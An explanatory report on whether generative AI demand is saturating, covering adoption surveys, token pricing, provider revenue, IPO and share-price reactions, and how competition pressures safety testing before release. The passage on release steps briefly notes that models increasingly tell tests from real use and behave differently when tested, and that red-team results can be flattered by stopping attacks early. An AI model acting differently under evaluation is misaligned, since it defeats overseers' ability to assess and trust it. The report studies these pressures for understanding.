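# Whether the generative AI market is becoming saturated, and how competition among model providers affects safety

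## The market for AI models and the ways competition can affect safety

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or other material on request. A small number of companies build the large models behind it, and they compete for customers, investment and technical leadership. One question is whether demand is running out, or whether rival models have become so alike that nobody can charge much for them. Another is how competition affects safety, since the companies decide how long to test a model before they sell it, and a model can harm people who never bought it.

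### The supply chain and the companies in it

Economists describe the industry as a stack of layers, each supplying the next. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, lists five: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. Chip designers and manufacturers make the processors. According to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, data-centre operators install these in racks of servers, and cloud providers sell access to the computing power. Developers use that power to train foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and suited to many uses. Applications, such as coding tools and customer-service bots, let people use a foundation model.

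Some layers of the market are far more crowded than others. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*, a summary of research by Andrea Asoni, Chiara Farronato and colleagues, reports that the application layer has about 1,600 active firms, while a few firms dominate chips. Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon operate in several layers, renting out computing power, designing their own chips and partnering with model developers. The OECD finds that prices for foundation models have fallen and that technical leadership has changed hands repeatedly. But it expects the risks to competition to grow, because few firms control the computing power, data and skills that every developer needs.

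Frontier developers are companies that build models at or near the highest capability available. In late 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic (which sells Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models) and Google (Gemini). Elon Musk's xAI sells Grok. These companies' main products are closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or a licensed host. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot release open-weight models. They publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify the models, and they cannot withdraw them afterwards.

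Developers earn money in three main ways. Consumers pay for subscriptions, such as Claude Pro at $20 a month. Businesses whose programs call the model pay by the token, a unit of text of roughly three quarters of a word. Large customers sign contracts that reserve capacity at a fixed rate. According to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile of Anthropic, token sales bring in the most revenue and reserved capacity earns the best margin.

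When a provider charges by the token, its revenue depends more on the amount of work its models do than on the number of customers. According to Sacra, a research firm, Anthropic's Claude Code takes a task such as fixing a bug, reads the customer's code, edits files, runs tests and returns the changes for review. This uses many more tokens than answering a question in a chat window. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth for this reason.

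Revenue figures in the news are hard to compare because the two largest sellers count sales differently. The figures are usually "annualised", meaning that recent sales are projected over a year. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's. A source told Axios that OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's total by only 6 to 10 percent (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). Both estimates come from unnamed people, but they show that a ranking by revenue can depend on the accounting method.

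### What people mean by saturation

Strictly, a market is saturated when most potential buyers already buy the product and use or spending is growing slowly. In practice, people also call a market saturated when they mean only that most buyers have adopted the product, that spending has stopped growing, or that cheaper models are good enough for most tasks. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

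Revenue from generative AI can keep growing after most businesses have adopted it, because a company that reports "some use" may have only a handful of chat subscriptions and a great deal of room to spend more. Asoni and colleagues surveyed 323 business leaders in May 2025, and nearly 90 percent reported some use of generative AI in their organisations, so by that measure the business market was close to full. Anthropic still took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a figure discussed by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, compared with nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Some of this revenue may have come from customers won from rivals.

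Spending can also stall long before most buyers have adopted the product, because budgets run out or the remaining customers distrust it. Falling prices can keep spending flat even as use grows. If the price per token halves while use doubles, revenue stays the same.

Even if cheap models are good enough for most tasks, total spending could still rise. If the price halves and use triples, spending rises by half, and many of the new users may be buyers whom the old price kept out. Complaints about cost are common. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant said that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month, and Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, said that some open models "are as good without the price tag". These are anecdotes about one supplier's prices, and a company could well move its routine work to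 a cheap model and spend the savings on harder work for an expensive one.

### Switching, multihoming and concentration

The good-enough claim resembles what economists call commoditisation, in which rival products become interchangeable, so buyers choose mainly on price. How far commoditisation goes depends partly on switching costs, meaning the money, time and disruption involved in changing supplier. It also depends on multihoming, which is using several competing suppliers at once.

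The evidence on switching costs is mixed. Most of the leaders surveyed by Asoni and colleagues reported using more than one provider, typically some mix of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Claude and Gemini. By contrast, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note, puts Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54 percent and argues that it is too embedded in customers' software pipelines and compliance procedures for a better rival model to displace it. According to the note, a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, while switching costs do not decay in the same way. Both findings can hold for the same company, which might let its staff choose among four chatbots but still need months to rebuild its software pipeline around a different model. The difference matters for safety because a developer whose customers can switch quickly has more to lose by launching late.

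Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. Write each firm's market share in percent as *s*, square every share, and add up the results:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent give an index of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives the maximum, 100² = 10,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when there are fewer firms or when their sizes are less equal. American competition authorities generally call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. The three-firm and four-firm markets are both well above that threshold, and a market of equal firms needs at least six to fall below it (10,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 1,667).

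The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of market concentration depends on how the market is defined. In a teaching note, *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, Snyder (2024) recalls Jeff Bezos telling Congress that Amazon accounted for less than 1 percent of a $25 trillion market. Concentration among AI developers would likewise differ depending on whether one measured coding tools, chatbots or token sales. The index also doesn't measure turnover, so three firms that swap first place every few months can have the same HHI as three that never do, even though they face different competitive pressure.

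### From finished model to release

Suppose a frontier developer has just finished training a model. A careful developer then goes through roughly five steps before everyone can use it.

The process starts with capability tests, in which staff measure whether the model can do dangerous things, such as help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They compare the results with the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts. This step mainly takes time, because much of the testing has to wait for the finished model. It is also getting harder to do well, as models increasingly distinguish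 tests from real use and behave differently when tested.

If the model crosses a threshold, or the testers cannot rule it out, the developer adds safeguards and tests them. It may filter the model's answers, vet its users or train it to refuse certain requests. A red team then plays the attacker and tries to get past the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues point out that the outcome varies with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and what tools the model has. A developer in a hurry can therefore get a better-looking result by stopping the attacks sooner. Safeguards also reduce product quality. A filter strict enough to stop a would-be poisoner will turn away some legitimate biologists, who may take their work to a competitor.

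The next step is outside evaluation, in which independent assessors get access to the model before launch. Some are embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Outside evaluation takes more time and involves some loss of secrecy. The developer then writes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards that usually appears at release. Writing the card mainly takes staff time, although rivals can also learn something from a candid one.

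Last, the developer chooses between a staged release, which starts with a limited group of users, and a full release to everybody. A staged release lets the developer fix problems while few people have the model, but it loses sales in the meantime. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it cannot take them back.

Money is probably the smallest obstacle to safety testing for the largest developers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion, which would easily pay for a testing programme but could not shorten one that needs six weeks to three. The company also still decides whether to release a model, and Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating, before release, its judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

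### How competition reaches the decision

Competition can affect safety most directly by discouraging developers from delaying a release for more testing. A developer that holds back a model for another month of tests loses the extra sales the model would have brought, and perhaps some customers permanently. People outside the company can't easily estimate that loss. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month, but most of that would have continued with the older models. If each developer cuts its testing because the others do or might, the result is a race to the bottom. Researchers use formal models of the industry to study when that happens.

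The second route is through externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than those who cause them. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the harm falls on the victim and doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Lawsuits can make the developer pay for some of that harm, but a company can't lose more than it owns. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

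Investors add pressure for growth. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models, and notes that the share offering's reported $2 trillion target is about 31 times July's annualised revenue. Anthropic has some legal protection from this pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before first selling shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This status does not relieve the pressure to pay suppliers. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, which it can hardly pay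 for without rapid growth.

Competition can also encourage developers to make their models safer. Business customers want products that work, and a developer known for reliability may win them. If rivals then copy its practices to keep up, the result is a race to the top. This argument is weaker for harms to people other than the buyer, because buyers pay for their own safety. A company that buys a coding agent cares a lot whether it deletes the company's database, but has much less reason to care whether the same model helps a stranger plan an attack on someone else.

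Reputation extends the incentive somewhat further, since a public disaster would also frighten customers it did not harm. But restraint can also damage a company's reputation. In February 2026 the US government fell out with Anthropic because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic now warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, regardless of how the courts rule.

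Finally, profits can pay for safety work that a company struggling to survive would cut. This is an argument for some market power, but it holds only if managers spend the profits on safety.

Bengio and colleagues cautiously support the worry that competition harms safety. They write that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against firms that put speed first, and that firms which do extra testing before a release risk losing market share to less cautious rivals. They see governments as similarly reluctant to slow their own developers if other countries do not. They explain how competition could reduce safety but do not estimate how much testing it has removed, or how many customers firms lose by delaying a release. They report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, with "limited evidence on their long-term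 effectiveness", partly because too few incidents are reported to tell how well current practices work.

So the evidence has to come from particular episodes. For each one, the questions are what pressure the developer faced (such as a rival's launch, a price cut or a demand from investors), what actually changed in testing or release, as opposed to what executives said about it, and what else could explain the change. A developer may shorten testing because it is cutting corners to beat a competitor, but also because the model is a minor update or because software now does work that testers used to do by hand. Similarly, a delay that a company attributes to safety may be due as much to a shortage of chips.

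## Whether demand for AI is saturating: spending and use in 2026

Published estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2026 range from about 20 percent to nearly 90 percent. The evidence on spending is also mixed. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, but some of the heaviest corporate users of AI cut their spending in the middle of that quarter. Most of these numbers are compatible because they measure different things.

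### How many businesses and people use AI

Ramp, a US company whose software manages business spending, publishes a monthly index of AI adoption based on what its customers buy. The index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as an adopter if it paid any amount for an AI product or service that month. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) puts the September figure at 55.9 percent. The US Census Bureau, which surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses, found that 19.8 percent were using AI in the period ending 3 May.

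The difference in dates explains little of this gap. Ramp's index has lately risen by about a percentage point a month, so four months might account for four of the 36 points. The difference in samples probably matters most. The Census Bureau's sample represents all American businesses, including the restaurants, hotels and builders that adopt AI least. Ramp's covers only firms that chose a modern spending platform, which are probably more inclined to buy software. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports from Ramp's data that industry matters much more than firm size, with software, publishing and finance far ahead of construction and food services. The post also says the index shows that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI, which is too strong, since the figure describes only Ramp's customers.

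Ramp and the Census Bureau also define adoption differently, which can raise either figure relative to the other. Ramp counts a firm that pays for a subscription nobody opens, but not one whose staff use only a free chatbot. The Census Bureau does the reverse, because it asks whether the business used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, having previously asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so a chart that joins its older and newer figures will show a jump that may have little to do with changes in AI use.

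The estimate of nearly 90 percent comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. According to Benaich, 36 percent of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, and regular use in a single business function was enough for an organisation to count as using AI. The estimate closely matches the result of Asoni and colleagues' survey of business leaders, and large organisations that don't use AI anywhere have become rare.

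By broader measures, the business market is still some way from saturated. Ramp's index rose to 56.8 percent in October, a slightly larger gain than in September. According to FRED Blog, the share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI levelled off after most of 2025, but overall adoption kept rising because more firms were paying Anthropic.

Consumer use is larger in absolute terms. Sacra reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026 and that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in the same month. The two figures can't be added together because many people use both apps, and monthly use is a much weaker sign of demand than weekly use. A billion weekly users is roughly an eighth of the world's population, and further growth may become harder in rich countries well before it does elsewhere. User counts are also a poor measure of revenue, because ChatGPT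 has a free version (on which OpenAI has begun testing advertisements) and a new user may bring in almost nothing.

### How much businesses spend

Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers reached a new peak in October, 1.65 percent above September. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, has warned for much of the autumn that assumptions of rapid growth are breaking down. Twelve months of growth at October's rate would raise spending by about 22 percent. That would be fast for most industries, but it is far slower than AI developers' growth in the spring.

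Total AI spending depends heavily on a few buyers. In Ramp's data, 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The median firm in that top group spent $10,200 per employee in October, compared with $801 in the top tenth of firms and $16.32 at the median business. If the top 1 percent cut their spending by a tenth, revenue would fall by 8 percent, and all other businesses would have to spend 40 percent more to make up the loss.

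The top 1 percent of companies cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Earlier in the year, some companies had ranked employees by token use, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had insisted that an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year. Amazon and Meta dropped their rankings in May. By September, Kharazian was hearing from companies that had made cheaper models the default for their staff.

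The August cut did not last, and spending in the top group rose by 9 percent in October. It is hard to tell how far the group has recovered, because Ramp's monthly releases are hard to reconcile. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) gives a July median of $7,400. A cut of nearly 10 percent would reduce that to about $6,700, yet Roytburg reports $7,200 in early September, and the October figure is $3,000 higher than Roytburg's. Ramp may have revised its data, or the membership of the top group may have changed. The direction of each month's change is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

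Ramp's data also miss AI purchases that firms don't pay for through Ramp, which are common among large firms. This matters more for measuring spending than adoption. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). A company that moved its purchases from a corporate card to a cloud contract would appear in Ramp's data to have cut back.

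### How revenue can fall while use grows

If the price of tokens drops from *P*₀ to *P*₁, the quantity sold must grow by

*P*₀ ÷ *P*₁ − 1

for revenue to stay where it was. Roytburg reports that the average price American businesses paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 at its peak in March to $0.68 by September. That is a fall of 41 percent, and it takes a rise of 69 percent in volume to offset it (1.15 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.69). Take a customer that bought a billion tokens a month in March:

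| Tokens bought per month | Price per million | Monthly bill | Change from March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 million (March) | $1.15 | $1,150 | |
| 1,000 million | $0.68 | $680 | −41% |
| 1,500 million | $0.68 | $1,020 | −11% |
| 1,691 million | $0.68 | $1,150 | none |
| 2,000 million | $0.68 | $1,360 | +18% |

A customer whose use grew by half would pay the developer 11 percent less. Demand would therefore appear to be shrinking if measured by revenue, even though the number of tokens used had risen sharply.

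The $0.68 is an average over everything that businesses bought, so it can fall without any developer cutting a price, for example when a customer moves half its work from an expensive model to a cheap one. Kharazian attributes the decline both to price cuts forced by competition and to customers switching to cheaper models.

Kharazian reports that the average token price fell a further 21 percent in October, while spending on tokens grew by 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic. If spending grew by 1 to 2 percent overall, we can roughly estimate that customers used nearly 30 percent more tokens that month. This suggests that demand is not saturated, although some of the extra tokens may come from models that write more to do the same job.

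### Whether cheaper models are good enough

Ramp's data on individual models are better evidence than token prices alone of whether customers still want the best model available. Anthropic launched Fable 5 as its most capable model, at roughly $10 per million tokens, twice the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. PYMNTS reports that a month after launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of the money they spent there. Sol accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's tokens in its first month. Kharazian concluded that Fable 5 had revealed an upper limit on what businesses will pay.

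A month is a short trial, however. Companies often test a new model before they move important work to it, which might partly explain Fable 5's slow start. But other evidence is consistent with Kharazian's conclusion. According to Roytburg, the share of business use going to frontier models fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September, as companies turned to mid-priced models such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet.

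Yet frontier models accounted for 69.5 percent of what Ramp's customers spent in October, up from 67.7 percent the month before. Frontier models cost several times as much per token, so they can do a minority of the work and still bring in most of the revenue. Developers can tolerate this as long as their best model stays clearly ahead of the cheap ones, including those their rivals sell.

### Revenue at Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia

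Anthropic's share prospectus covers all of the company's sales, so it can be used to check Ramp's sample. The version filed on 26 October stopped at the end of June, and an amendment on 2 November added unaudited results for the third quarter. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, calculates that growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. The number of dollars added also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. That is stronger evidence of a slowdown, because some slowing in percentage terms is inevitable as a company gets bigger.

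Price cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown. Anthropic estimates that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, so sales would have grown by roughly $6 billion without them. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and Sacra estimates annualised revenue of $80 billion for October, well above the third quarter's average rate of $68 billion.

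Very little about demand can be inferred from Anthropic's losses, which are mostly an accounting charge. The charge made up $94 billion of its $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. When its shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and the company must record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. A similar charge made up $34 billion of its $42 billion loss in 2025, Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations took in $6.6 billion more cash than they paid out.

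The operating result, which leaves out that charge, is more informative. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributes the loss to $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations and $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. A company losing customers would be unlikely to rent expensive extra computing power to serve them. However, some of that capacity may have gone into research and training, and the filing's total for computing costs doesn't separate those uses from serving customers.

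The customer figures in the prospectus suggest that Anthropic's growth came more from increased spending by existing customers than from new ones. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that the customers it had in autumn 2025 were together spending about nine times as much by September 2026. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue over nine months but 21 percent in the third quarter, which suggests that Anthropic was becoming somewhat less dependent on them. About 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year brought in 74 percent of revenue, and some 40 million smaller ones brought in the rest.

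Few of these customers have promised to stay. Sacra reports that Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, less than it earned in the third quarter. But it has committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within twelve months, about as much as it would earn in a year at the third quarter's rate. This adds to the pressure to launch new models on time.

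Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, published in spring 2026, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had reportedly questioned in private whether the company could pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow faster. But Google had been winning consumers from ChatGPT, and Anthropic reached $30 billion in annualised revenue, its target for the end of 2026, eight months early. OpenAI's customers could switch to competitors, so its missed targets are weak evidence about the market as a whole. The targets may also have been too ambitious. The shift away from OpenAI may have reversed by the summer. OpenAI claimed that its revenue from businesses grew by 32 percent between June and July, and Roytburg suggests that much of this growth came from taking a larger share of the market.

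Further up the supply chain, demand shows no sign of slowing. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, double that of a year earlier, with about 93 percent coming from data centres. But Nvidia's customers are mostly cloud providers and AI developers, who order chips according to how much AI they expect to sell later. Some companies build data centres before they have signed any tenants. Chip sales could therefore keep rising for a while after businesses and consumers stop buying more AI, and then fall abruptly.

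### The fall in AI shares

Investors became much less confident in the autumn. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), investors worried about how companies would finance their AI projects and whether the spending would pay off, and feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Other technology companies postponed share sales, leaving only Anthropic's on a once busy autumn calendar, according to KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026).

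Anthropic went ahead with its initial public offering on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price of $83, although the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3 percent that day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). American share indexes hit seven-month lows at the same time (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

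Neither the fall nor the successful debut measures demand, because a share's price depends on the profits investors expect over many years, and on interest rates, politics and the cost of borrowing. If investors expect sales to double and then learn that sales will rise by half, the share price falls even though demand is growing quickly. Cheaper tokens can also lower the share price by reducing future profits, even as customers use more AI. Kharazian gives an example from November, when investors marked down SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, because of his ties to the Trump administration. The proportion of Ramp's customers paying the company had just risen by 2.2 percentage points in a month, to 6.3 percent.

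But share prices can affect demand later. The top 1 percent of spenders in Ramp's data are largely technology, finance and technical-services firms backed by venture capital. If falling markets make investors less willing to fund such firms, many of AI's biggest customers could cut their budgets at the same time.

### The case for saturation and the case against

The case that demand is close to its limit starts with software engineering. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and their spending was below its summer peak even though they were using more AI. No other department has yet shown growth like engineering's early in the year. The returns have also disappointed many buyers, which gives them a good reason to cap their AI budgets. Axios cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain in which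 40 percent reported cost savings from AI of less than 10 percent, and in McKinsey's survey only 37 percent of respondents credited AI with any positive effect on operating profit.

There may also be a limit on how much AI a workforce can use. Developers hope to sell agents that work around the clock, but Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, finds that businesses' token use follows the working week. Sunday's share fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for ordinary card purchases. An even spread over the week would put it at 14.3 percent. Kharazian infers that employees still start and supervise most of the work, in which case demand can't grow much faster than people find new tasks to hand over. This inference is less certain than the data, because an agent that answers customers' complaints unsupervised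 will still be busiest on weekdays, when customers complain most.

The argument against saturation is that most of the economy has not yet bought much AI. The median business on Ramp's platform spends about the price of one cheap subscription per employee each month, and four in five American businesses reported no recent use of AI in the Census Bureau's spring survey. New uses can also grow quickly once they work. Customer-support teams' share of the spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. And if agents do still need supervision, the market for unsupervised agents has barely begun to develop.

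The case against saturation is stronger than the case for it, in both adoption and spending. Adoption is still rising on Ramp's measure and is nearly complete only among large organisations, where an organisation counts as an adopter if a single team uses AI. Spending growth slowed sharply in the second half of 2026, but spending among Ramp's customers was at a record in October and Anthropic's sales were still rising by several billion dollars a quarter. The heaviest users cut their spending for one month, but this did not begin a long decline, and a few months of slow growth are not enough evidence that spending is near its limit.

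The claim that cheaper models are good enough for most tasks has the best support. Businesses moved a large part of their work to mid-priced models during the summer and mostly declined to pay double for Fable 5. Kharazian expects customer support, the fastest-growing use, to run on cheap, fast models too. A frontier developer then earns most of its money from the smaller share of work that needs the best model, and it can charge a high price for that work only until a rival matches that model. So the pressure to release the next model quickly can be intense even while the market is still growing.

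## DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 and the falling price of AI models

Two Chinese companies have released open-weight models that came close to the best closed ones, DeepSeek with R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot with Kimi K3 in July 2026. If buyers treated AI models as interchangeable, each release should have pulled customers and profits away from the developers of closed models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares how share prices moved and how the industry developed after the two releases. American share indexes fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies had the heaviest losses.

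### What the two models cost

DeepSeek priced R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $2.19 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). OpenAI charged about 27 times as much, $15 and $60, for o1-preview, R1's closest rival on reasoning problems. R1 also cost less than OpenAI's general-purpose model, GPT-4o, which was priced at $2.50 and $10. Because DeepSeek had published the weights, any company with enough chips could run R1 and sell access to it, so no single seller could set the price far above the cost of renting the chips.

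DeepSeek also reported that training its base model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A widely cited estimate for GPT-4 is $79 million. Analysts later doubted DeepSeek's figures, but investors in January 2025 reacted to the figures as reported.

Moonshot priced K3 much closer to the frontier, at $3 and $15. That was roughly half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ($5 and $30) but more than twice that of GLM-5.2 ($1.40 and $4.40), an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. K3's token price understates what it cost to use, because it produced more output than most models. On a set of tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, K3 produced about 130 million output tokens, against a median of 63 million. Running the whole set cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with Sol and $712 with GLM-5.2. K3 therefore cost about 29 percent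 less than Sol per task, but it ran at less than half the speed.

### What investors seem to have learned

Taboga measures the change in closing prices from the first to the last day of a short window around each release. R1 came out on 20 January, but prices moved mainly between the 24th and the 27th, after outside analyses and data on its adoption had circulated. Prices reacted almost immediately to K3, which was released on 16 July.

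| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |

In January 2025 investors seem to have concluded that the industry might need far fewer chips. If a company could train and run a model as good as R1 for so little, other developers' plans for data centres looked excessive, and Nvidia had the most to lose. K3 showed only that one more company could supply a near-frontier model at roughly the existing price. That was bad mainly for developers with little else to sell, such as Zhipu, which had offered the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 overtook it. Alibaba and Tencent also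 publish strong open-weight models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares barely moved.

This reading fits the figures, but the method can't establish it. A full event study would estimate how each share would have moved without the news, usually from its past relationship with the market, and subtract that from the actual change. Taboga reports the raw changes and warns against treating them as effects of the releases. Both windows fell during earnings season, and the July window also coincided with a wider repricing of chip shares and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Other news may have hidden part of a release's effect as easily as it exaggerated it, so the raw changes don't even set an upper limit on that effect.

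A war can hardly explain why Zhipu's shares fell more than seven times as far as Nvidia's, but Zhipu's high valuation may explain part of the difference. According to Fortune (2026), its shares had risen by more than 1,100 percent by mid-July, and at times the market valued the company at over $127 billion, although its revenue the year before was $106 million. Shares that expensive can fall a long way on modest bad news. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax had listed its shares in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have lowered their share prices as much.

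The fear about chips proved wrong, at least over the following year. Nvidia's revenue was $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and reached $82 billion in the same months a year later. Cheaper tokens encouraged people to use many more of them, and newer models needed more tokens for each task. When a resource becomes cheaper to use, total consumption can rise, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

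### Where the traffic went

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. Switching between them takes little technical work, so commoditisation should show up on OpenRouter earlier than in most of the market.

Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 percent of the tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace in the week beginning 20 January 2025. By the week beginning 20 July 2026, their share had fallen to 23 percent. Their weekly use still grew nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, because OpenRouter's total weekly traffic grew from 0.53 trillion to 58 trillion.

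The timing makes it hard to credit either release with the shift. A year after R1, the four developers' share was still 62 percent, and K3 had been available for only a few days when the 23 percent week began. Nearly all of the decline came in the first half of 2026, when many cheap models were competing. The decline was also a surprise, because *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, had concluded that open-weight models had settled at an equilibrium of roughly 30 percent.

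OpenRouter's data leave out much of the market. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, acknowledge that the data miss enterprise use, models that organisations host themselves and closed internal systems. The data also exclude people who subscribe to ChatGPT and, for example, a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic. OpenRouter's users also have unusual tastes, since more than half of the open-weight use in the study was role-play and storytelling. Roytburg reports that only 3.6 percent of the businesses in Ramp's spending data used open or Chinese models in September 2026. That figure may be somewhat low, because a firm that runs an open-weight model on rented servers might appear to be buying only computing power.

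Developers' share of tokens can also differ greatly from their share of revenue. Taboga cites an analysis of OpenRouter data from mid-2025 in which closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average and open ones $0.23. At those prices, closed-model developers with 23 percent of the tokens would collect about 71 percent of the revenue if open models accounted for the rest.

### Two prices that move differently

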